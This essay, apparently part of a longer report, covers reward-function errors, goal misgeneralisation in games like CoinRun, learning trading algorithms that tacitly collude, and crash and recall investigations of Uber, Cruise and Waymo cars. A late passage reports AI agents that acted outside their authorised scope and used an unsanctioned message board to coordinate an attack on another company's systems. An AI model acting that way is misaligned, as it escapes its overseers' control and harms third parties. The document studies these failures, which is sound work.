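G is the total reward for a drive and p is the probability of success. For the intersection reward described earlier, Knox and colleagues estimated totals of −1 for waiting until time runs out, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for a crash. The equation gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835, which is roughly five successful crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so driving scores better than waiting if the car travels more than about 110 metres per crash.

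This was one of the two reward functions that had passed the second check. The other, for driving through crowds, was the most cautious of the nine, yet it allowed a crash every 1.02 km. The researchers compared these figures with police-reported crashes in the United States, where 16- and 17-year-olds crash most often per kilometre and people in their fifties least often. They also roughly estimated the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old by multiplying the teenagers' rate by 37. Even the most cautious reward function would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

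The comparison is not entirely fair, but its flaws are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. One of the nine was for the racing game, and two were for short, difficult stretches of road where people also crash more often than average. The researchers also had to guess some of the distances.

Designers may set a low crash penalty deliberately, because a car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly and may learn never to move if the penalty is too high. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers can instead start with a car that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. These are good alternatives, but someone still has to decide what the true value is.

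They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't need to invent weights. Governments do this for deaths, and in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Suppose a taxi trip is worth $20 more than no trip, and the only harm is a risk of death. Trips are worth making if they cause fewer than one death per 580,000 trips. At 20 minutes a trip, that is one death per 193,000 hours, about five times the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used. Training would still favour fewer deaths, but designers who want a taxi to stay parked unless it is safer than a human driver have to add that as a separate limit.

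A trading system whose reward is the sum of its monthly percentage returns can be rewarded even when it loses money. Suppose it earns 1% in an ordinary month and loses 30% in a market crash, while cash earns nothing. The reward then favours trading when there are more than 30 ordinary months for each crash. At exactly 30, the rewards add up to zero, but the investor has lost nearly 6% of her money because returns compound (1.01³⁰ × 0.7 is about 0.94). The designers could fix this by rewarding the portfolio's growth instead, but a pension fund that can't survive a 30% loss would still need a limit on losses.

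The survey covered research systems, and companies mostly do not publish their reward functions. Tesla and Waymo have described in general terms what they reward, but outsiders cannot do these calculations without the numbers. Commercial systems may have much better rewards, or other safeguards such as Waymo's separate safety layer. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for 37% of its value, so a trained car might not behave as the totals suggest.

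### Predicting cost instead of need

A well-known specification error in forecasting comes from American health care. Hospitals used a commercial model to find patients who would benefit from extra help with complex illnesses. Its developers chose the cost of a patient's future care as the target variable, using it as a proxy for how much care the patient would need.

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom this model had given the same risk score. Cost depends on whether people can get care as well as on how ill they are, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The model predicted this lower spending correctly, so Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for the same help.

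Ordinary testing would miss this problem even if the forecast were perfect. Two patients might each have five chronic illnesses, but one sees her doctors regularly and her care costs $12,000 a year, while the other can't easily take time off work for appointments and her care costs $7,000. If the hospital offers help to anyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, a perfect forecast selects only the first patient. The squared error is already zero, so improving the algorithm would not help the second. If the hospital predicted the number of chronic illnesses instead, both patients would have the same forecast and the hospital would treat them alike.

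When Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model to predict illness instead of cost, the share of Black patients among those it selected rose substantially. They then worked with the model's maker on a target that combined health and cost, which removed most of the difference.

Somebody had chosen cost, which is easy to measure because hospitals send bills. The unequal treatment followed from that choice and from the records, though nobody wrote it into the model. A share-forecasting model can have the same kind of fault, for instance if it predicts only returns when the pension fund using it needs steady income.

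### Learning a reward from preferences

If people find it hard to write down weights but easy to say which of two drives is better, designers can work from those judgements. Muslimani and colleagues (2025) propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences. When there are no ties, it is the share of pairs that the function and the person rank the same way minus the share they rank differently. It runs from −1 to 1.

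One of their examples gives 10 points for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing is then worth 9 − 5 = 4 points, more than staying parked. A person might prefer to stay parked but agree with the rest of the ranking. The four options (arriving, staying parked, crashing and the gamble) form six pairs, and the person and the points rank five of them the same way and one differently, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. It is this high even though the disagreement is about whether to take a one-in-ten risk of crashing, because the coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however dangerous it is.

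The researchers tested the score on 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, who chose between ready-made reward functions for a small test problem. With the score, the rate at which they picked one that produced good behaviour rose by 41%.

A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), set a harder task. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tuned the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft, changing them more than 40 times on average. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the practitioners had seen the score, and in 20% if they had not. The groups had only six and five people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. But even with the score, the practitioners' rewards did much worse than the simulator's standard reward, which produced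 a success rate of 100%.

The researchers then had a computer fit the weights to 148 comparisons made by one person. This produced a success rate of 70%, about the same as that of the practitioners who had seen the score.

They also tried the method in the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, using comparisons that favoured either aggressive or timid driving. The computer lowered the penalty weight for collisions from the standard 0.5 to almost zero for the aggressive style and raised it to 2.4 for the timid one. The aggressive cars hit other cars and left the track more often than cars trained on the standard reward, but did not finish in significantly better positions. The method worked as intended, since the comparisons favoured aggressive driving. On a public road, the choice of whose comparisons to use would matter as much as the method.

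*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a more careful way to choose both the terms of a reward and their weights. Designers first ask why each of their goals matters. Avoiding traffic, for example, may be a way to save time. They then choose a measure for each underlying goal and find the weights by asking questions about imaginary trips. If a passenger would pay a $5 toll to save ten minutes but would not pay $10, a minute is worth at least 50 cents to her but less than a dollar. The computer chooses each question to rule out about half of the remaining possible weights, so a reward with few terms should need few questions.

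Shi and Knox present the method without an experiment, and one of their examples shows how easily a designer can choose a poor proxy. They measure "minimize collisions" by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). A crash causes a high peak, but so does emergency braking that prevents a crash. They recommend using several proxies for each goal so that a system can't easily exploit all of them at once.

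### Rewards from language models

Engineers can also describe what they want in words and have a language model write the reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for rewards that would make a car win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. A filter kept the five that agreed best with earlier preferences, and the researchers trained a car on each. GPT-4.1 compared videos and driving data to pick the best car. One of the researchers then commented on that car's driving, and GPT-4o used the comments in the next round.

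The researchers ran the whole process ten times. All ten final cars stayed within the limits on collisions and time off the track, and three beat GT Sophy, a superhuman racing system with a reward that experts had designed by hand. When a language model wrote the comments instead of a person, only three of the ten cars stayed within the limits, so the method's reliability depended largely on a few human comments.

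The automatic filter probably contributed little. It uses a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, and Ma and colleagues found that it predicted which car would do better only after about 100 comparisons, but their runs never collected more than 40. GPT-4.1 was more useful as a judge. It agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% of the time.

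Revolve, an earlier method for driving, also has a language model write reward functions as code. It tests them on drives that people have rated, keeps the best and has the model write new ones. *DriveMind* (2025) warns that the code may be invalid or fit the rated drives too closely. In a version where the system labels its own drives, the process can also reinforce unintended biases.

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025) let a language model score the driving directly. Their paper, *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, tested two small models on a simulated motorway. In one setting, Gemma3-12B avoided a collision in 94% of drives when it controlled the car itself, compared with 79% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But it drove at close to 20 metres per second, the bottom of the scale, although the instructions asked for about 30 when safe. When the models only scored the driving during training,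 the results fell between those of direct control and ordinary reinforcement learning.

Anvar and colleagues blame a bias towards caution in the models. The instructions given to the models may also have contributed, because they put safety first and allowed slowing down "when unsure", without specifying how much speed was worth giving up. Instructions in words can leave the relative weights of such goals undecided, and a formula that does set them can still get them wrong.

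Developers can also train a model to score driving. *DriveReward* (2026) reports that using one raised a car's score on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, from 40.2 to 51.4, even though the scoring model had learned from a different dataset. But a benchmark score does not measure how many crashes the reward would allow. Large models that process both images and text are also too slow to score every frame in training, which involves millions of steps, according to *DriveVLM-RL* (2026).

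### Finding errors before deployment

Errors like these in written objectives are easier to repair than habits that a network has picked up from drivers. Tesla removed its rolling stop with one update, and the makers of a health model can give it a new target. But a repair doesn't help people affected before someone found the error, so it matters which checks can catch errors in advance.

Wrong weights are the easiest mistake to catch. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to compare the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked, and to work out how many crashes the reward function allows. These two checks would have caught the wrong weights in all nine reward functions before any training. An investment firm can test its objective the same way by writing down a few possible histories of its portfolio, asking the client to rank them, and checking that the objective ranks them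 in the same order.

Loopholes often appear only after training, so engineers have to look for them in simulation. When a simulated car does something unwanted, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the drive just enough to remove the behaviour and calculating the total reward for both versions. If the unwanted version scores higher, the reward function is probably flawed. Otherwise, the reward function may be fine and the car may need more training.

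Designers need data on the outcome a proxy replaces to detect that the proxy is poor. The health model's makers could have compared its scores with patients' illnesses for Black and white patients separately before selling it. To find errors introduced by adjusting an objective by trial and error, designers need to test on roads and with lengths of training that they did not use while tuning.

Missing cases are the hardest to find in advance. A list of outcomes like the one Knox and colleagues drew up helps, especially if cyclists, passengers and regulators add to it, but it can include only what someone has thought of.

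## Do deployed systems pursue aims that nobody gave them?

When a simulated racing car stays in the middle of the track because its reward function penalises leaving it, the designers can find their mistake by reading the formula. Some trained systems go wrong even though the formula is right, and people disagree about whether they have acquired their own aims.

One view is that a computer optimises whatever people gave it, so any surprising behaviour comes from a human error that nobody has traced yet. Engineers who look hard enough should find a different choice of data, objective or network that would have prevented it. This view also gives a company more reason to check its own work than blaming the machine's aims would.

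The opposing view is that training only keeps parameters that score well, and does not install an objective in the network. Two sets of parameters can score equally well on the training examples but behave differently elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) warn that a system trained on one objective may pursue a proxy instead. They compare training with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants. But most people care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible.

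### The coin that moved

Langosco and colleagues trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and during training it was always at the far right. When the researchers then put it in random places, the networks generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end.

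In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. For example, a player in a game reached the end without the coin, even though its reward function never gave points for doing so. The reward function contained no mistake, and the player scored badly on it. With a specification error, the unwanted behaviour would have earned a high score on the reward that people wrote.

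An overall success rate can hide this failure, because a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained player got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline player. The trained player may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that the player did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. This supports people who blame human error, because the designers' choice of levels had caused the failure.

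Sometimes training needs a lot of variety to keep a system from learning the wrong goal. In a maze game, the researchers trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide, even though it was no longer reliable, until the region was quite large.

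Designers also have to notice which features of the target could vary. In another maze, the target during training was a yellow line. When the player then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nobody had decided whether colour or shape mattered, so the player's preference depended on the network and the training method.

Another game rewarded the player for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the player still went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

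### When is it fair to speak of a goal?

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call a system's behaviour consistent with a goal if it amounts to performing some task well. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally or to want it. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, the system must also be capable of the intended task in the new situation.

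One of their examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, the agent learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still steered around obstacles without trouble but kept losing points, even though its inputs included those losses. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is an ordinary loss of skill.

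Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a language model, without any reinforcement learning. They gave it ten examples of sums with two unknown values, in which the model's output was a question about each value and then the answer. When they prompted it with 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?"

Several goals can explain the same behaviour, so researchers need situations in which those goals would lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun player might have been heading for the wall or just to the right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the player went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The training method also uses a second network, called a critic, to estimate how many points the player will earn from a given situation. Its estimates were highest just before the wall. One reward function had therefore produced two networks with different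 proxies, neither of which anyone had chosen.

The researchers also tried a formal test on a small grid. It calculates how probable a path would be if the mover were heading for a particular square, and how probable if the mover were following a fixed rule for moving from each square. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a mover was pursuing a goal when it went to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 when it got stuck after the researchers changed its starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as systems grow, so engineers could not use it on a driving network.

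*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a simpler check, which is to score trained agents on both the true goal and the proxy goal, without using the proxy in training. Proxy scores were high where true scores were low, which suggests that the agents that failed were still skilled but were using their skill to pursue the proxy goal.

*Institutional AI* (2026) calls studies of this kind the most direct empirical evidence for "spontaneous goal emergence". "Spontaneous" is too strong for the coin example, since the player's tendency to go right depended on where the designers had put the coins. "Human error" is also an incomplete description. The failure can be traced to a person, as the OECD says all objectives can, but nobody had compared "get the coin" with "go right" and picked the wrong one.

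### Forecasts that change the price

A model that forecasts returns can affect share prices if people trade on its forecasts. Suppose a share trades at $100 and the model correctly forecasts that it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares that investors buy push the price up by $1. If only one fund has the forecast, it makes the most profit by buying 6,000 shares, which raises the price to $106. Buying more would reduce its profit because each extra purchase raises the price it pays for all its shares.

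If two funds have the forecast and compete, each buys 4,000 shares and the price rises to $108. In general, n competing funds close n/(n + 1) of the gap between the price and the value. With ten funds the price reaches $110.91, which leaves a gain of about 1% instead of 12%. The funds' buying has made the forecast of the share's return wrong, even though the forecast of its value was right. This is one reason patterns in returns fade once investors know about them.

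A mistaken forecast can also appear to come true. Suppose the share is really worth $100, but all ten funds believe the forecast of $112. Their buying still takes the price to $110.91, so the model looks accurate until the funds sell or the company publishes disappointing results. If engineers train the next version on that month's prices, it will learn to treat the signals behind the mistake as reliable.

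Langosco and colleagues mention self-fulfilling prophecies as an undesirable way for a prediction system to meet a correct objective. Ordinary training does not reward a price forecaster for influencing prices, because the past returns it trains on stay the same whatever it predicts. The risk of a model learning to do so would be greater if a firm trained it by trial and error on the results of its published forecasts, since a forecast that moved the price towards itself would then earn a better score.

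### Trading algorithms that learned to hold back

The two competing funds in the example earn $16,000 each. If each bought only 3,000 shares, the price would stop at $106 and each would earn $18,000. But a fund that expects its rival to buy 3,000 does best by buying 4,500, which earns it $20,250 and leaves the rival with $13,500. Human traders might solve this problem by illegally agreeing to buy 3,000 each.

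In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market with two trading algorithms. Each algorithm received the asset's value as an input and chose how much to trade. The other participants were noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to value; investors who ignore news and buy more when the price is low; and a market maker, who sets the price. The algorithms could not communicate or see each other's orders, and each one's only objective was its own profit.

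Each used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation. A situation consisted of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, the algorithm changed one entry in the table:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

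At first the algorithms mostly placed random orders, but over time they increasingly chose the order with the highest estimate. In a market with little noise, they ended up with about three-quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which would mean about $17,500 each in the example.

Dou and colleagues explain how this happened. While both algorithms traded at random, large orders paid best, so both began placing large orders. Once both did so, the price moved strongly, profits fell, and their estimates for large orders fell too. Eventually, small orders had higher estimates than large ones after a moderate price move. Small orders kept the next price move moderate, so the algorithms kept returning to the same situations and their estimates for small orders rose further. After a strong price move, large orders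 still had the highest estimates.

The result works like a threat. When the researchers forced one algorithm to place a larger order for a single period, it made more money at its rival's expense. In the next period both traded aggressively and did worse. On average, the algorithms did not respond to small price disturbances, but they responded about equally to medium and very large ones, as if a disturbance had to pass a threshold. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the algorithms relied on the price to respond to each other.

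In a noisy market, an algorithm can infer little from prices about what the other algorithm did, yet the algorithms still earned extra profits because of a learning error. If noise traders buy at the same time as an algorithm places a large buy order, the algorithm takes a big loss and sharply lowers its estimate of that order's value. It then seldom tries the order again, so the estimate stays too low. If luck makes an estimate too high, the algorithm repeats the order and soon corrects the estimate. Luck affects large orders more, so the algorithms end up avoiding them. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

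| | Little noise, many investors who ignore news | Much noise, or few such investors |
|---|---|---|
| Why the algorithms hold back | A strong price move sets off aggressive trading | Bad luck has made large orders look worse than they are |
| Response when one places a larger order | Both trade aggressively in the next period | The other does not react |
| Effect of more noise | Less extra profit | More extra profit |
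| Effect of giving future profits less weight | Less extra profit | Almost none |
| Effect of many more algorithms | Less extra profit | Less extra profit |

Dou and colleagues warn that regulators who limit what trading algorithms remember may prevent the threats but make the learning error worse.

### Could this happen in a real market?

The simulated algorithms needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down. At one trade a second, day and night, that is between about 230 days and nearly 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using real money. This answers the objection about time, but their two algorithms learned by trading against each other, whereas rival firms train theirs separately. A firm's simulator would therefore have to contain a rival that behaved much like the real one.

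Economists have raised similar objections to earlier simulations of pricing algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that a million learning steps would take decades if prices changed every hour, and tries a newer algorithm to get around this. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes the random trials in such studies as a "costless pre-game", since the algorithms are not penalized for their mistakes. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) adds that many results depend heavily on the competing algorithms being alike. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), collusion also depends on the algorithms changing their prices at the same moment, which is unrealistic in most markets.

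Critics often attribute the high prices to algorithms that stop experimenting too early. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) traces this view to the economists Abada and Lambin. But *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) finds that cooperation can arise even when algorithms never stop experimenting, though they then keep switching strategies instead of settling on one.

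Others object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: the traders earn more than they would by competing, and each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. They acknowledge that the learning error might not count as collusion in earlier research's terminology. By July 2025, the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit the paper, so it had not yet passed peer review.

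The trading simulations are weak evidence that machines acquire new aims. In the market with little noise, the algorithms pursued profit, the aim people had given them, though by a method nobody had specified. The noisy market is closer to an example of a new aim, because an algorithm there behaved as if it disliked risk, though no one had programmed it to, and it could have earned more by trading more aggressively. But this apparent dislike came from inaccurate estimates, and better estimates would remove it.

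### Telling an acquired aim from an error

Suppose that every stop sign in a driving network's training clips has a white line painted on the road beside it. The network might learn to stop for signs or for lines, and no test on similar streets could show which. Engineers could find out by simulating streets where signs and lines appear separately. If the car stops smoothly at every line, even where there is no sign, and drives past signs that have no line, it has learned the wrong goal in Shah and colleagues' sense. If it brakes erratically or sometimes fails to stop at either, it has lost some of its skill. De Haan and colleagues' dashboard light posed a similar problem for imitation learning.

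Another test is how well the behaviour scores on the training objective. By this test, the rolling stop of Tesla's FSD version 12 is not an acquired aim, because the network gets a low loss by copying drivers who roll through stop signs. To show an acquired aim, engineers would need to find skilled driving that scores badly on the training objective and consistently achieves something else.

The known faults of deployed cars do not meet this standard. The cars that drove straight on from turn-only lanes might have learned to follow a wrong cue, but outsiders cannot retrain the network to find out. The games show that a system can learn a wrong goal even from a correct reward, and driving has far more cues that usually occur together than CoinRun does. So it is quite possible that some deployed cars have learned such proxies, but the evidence so far comes from games and simulations.

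Attributing aims to a return forecaster does little to help us predict its behaviour. Suppose a model trained in years when small companies did best learns to rank shares by size, and keeps doing so after the pattern ends. This fits Shah and colleagues' broad definition of a misgeneralised goal, but we would predict the same forecasts if we said only that the model relies on an outdated pattern. Attributing a goal to the CoinRun player is more useful, because it lets us predict that the player will get past obstacles it has never met in order to go right.

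The idea may be even more useful for general-purpose AI agents, some of which acted outside their authorised scope in 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines a case in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on another company's systems. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how training produced them.

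An agent with tools can write programs, send messages and combine many steps, so it can pursue a wrong goal in many ways, including some its designers never considered. A lane-keeping network or a return forecaster has only a few fixed outputs, so engineers know in advance which ones a wrong goal could affect. They can be less certain if a firm connects the forecaster to a trading algorithm that learns from its own profits. Before using the algorithm with real money, the firm could repeat Dou and colleagues' test by forcing one unusually large order in a simulated market and observing how the algorithms trade in the next period.

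## What have crash investigations and recalls found about who decided what?

Outsiders can seldom test a deployed car the way researchers test trading algorithms in a simulated market. But after a crash or recall, companies have to explain some of their design choices to the authorities. In the United States, NHTSA publishes carmakers' recall filings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes, but does not assign blame or legal liability.

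### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving at about 44 mph (71 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

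| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Predicted path, and the car's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
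| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the car sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

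The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software did not predict that she would walk into the car's path, largely because of two rules Uber's engineers had chosen.

Under one rule, the software assigned each class of object a typical goal. It treated a vehicle or bicycle in a lane as likely to continue along it, and an unknown object as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

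The other rule discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the software changed the object's class. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second takes about three seconds to cross one lane of that road, and a continuous record would show her moving sideways. The software restarted its record of the woman each time it reclassified her, sometimes after a few tenths of a second, so the record contained very little movement.

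Uber's engineers had also decided how the car should behave in an emergency, which they defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software then held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the car could still avoid a collision afterwards, it braked as hard as the two limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded a warning and slowed gently, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber told investigators that it added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

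Removing the pause alone would have lowered the speed of impact only slightly, from 39 mph to about 35, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Under the 5 m/s³ limit, it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and raised the limit to 20 m/s³. Together, those changes would have lowered the speed of impact to about 23 mph.

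The Volvo also had its own automatic braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said this was because both systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results probably overstate the system's performance. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, so engineers could have solved both problems earlier.

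That left the operator, who had a television show streaming on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at the company had watched her recordings beforehand. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine.

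| Decision | Who made it | Relation to human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks have no goal | Uber's engineers | Stated; the company also knew that people crossed there |
| An object loses its history when its class changes | Uber's engineers | The rule is stated; the failure to predict her path is implied and may have been unforeseen |
| No braking for one second, and no hard braking just to soften a crash | Uber's engineers | Stated, with the risk accepted to avoid false alarms |
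| Volvo's braking is off when Uber's software drives | Uber, with Volvo's help | Stated and accepted |
| One operator in each car instead of two | Uber's managers | Accepted, to run more cars |
| Looking at a phone | The operator | Against the rules, but Uber knew that some operators did it |

Uber as a company knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Its training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for them, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians. The engineers who wrote the prediction software may not have known what the trainers knew. In practice, Uber relied on the operator to respond to these pedestrians.

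The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

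There is good evidence that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a police visibility test on the same road at night, an officer driving slowly could see a pedestrian from 194 metres away. But the NTSB called long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", so Uber could have expected it. The operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. A second operator might have noticed her looking down, but Uber had removed that role about five months earlier.

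In a simulation of the crash, Uber's revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is encouraging, but engineers who already know about a crash can easily fix the software for that one case. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and drove below 25 mph.

### Cruise's pullover

The software did too little in the Tempe crash, but a driverless car in San Francisco made a crash worse by moving after it had stopped. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath.

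Cruise explained in a recall that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which pulling over is usually a sensible fallback. Engineers had explicitly chosen this manoeuvre. They probably did not foresee that the car would drag the person it had hit, but they could have by asking what the car should do if it did not know where that person was. A human driver in that position would probably get out and look. The remedy made cars stay where they were after this kind of collision.

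### Waymo and school buses

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its engineers had designed the taxis not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. So a taxi waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

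This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the taxis predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a taxi as obstructing a bus, and the taxi moved when it should have stayed still. Engineers working on prediction had therefore changed how the taxis behaved around school buses, apparently without meaning to.

- *22 September*: Waymo's first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a taxi stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).
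- *17 October*: NHTSA opened an investigation because of a media report about the Atlanta case.
- *October*: Waymo's engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events.
- *30 October*: A safety committee at Waymo decided to release a fix without waiting for the next scheduled update.
- *5 to 17 November*: Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles.
- *2 December*: Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

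The fix put waiting for the bus ahead of clearing the road. Censi and colleagues' rulebooks would express this as swapping two rules.

Waymo explicitly instructed its taxis to make way for priority vehicles. Driving past a stopped school bus followed from that instruction combined with the new predictions, and Waymo seems not to have foreseen it. But after its engineers identified the behaviour in October, Waymo accepted it for a few weeks by keeping the taxis in service until the fix reached them.

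Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school. Its lawyer described one case in which a taxi passed a bus "while the student was still in the road" (Michigan Public, 2025). On 24 November, NHTSA's director of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped during those hours, and mentioned 19 documented incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service and said that since the update its taxis had performed better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*.

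### Did the school-bus fix work?

The district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the district's total had reached 24 by 20 January 2026.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the company's recall fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

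Citations are a poor measure of how often the taxis break the law, because someone has to record the violation and then penalise the company. Waymo's first known case did not lead to a citation. The claim is still some evidence of improvement, because cameras on Austin's buses film vehicles that pass illegally, although schools were closed for part of that period.

The incidents after November do not prove that Waymo's fix failed to work as designed. The recall concerned one cause, a taxi's decision to clear the road. Taxis can also pass a school bus because they fail to recognise its signals or because a person gives them the wrong answer.

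### The question a taxi asked in Austin

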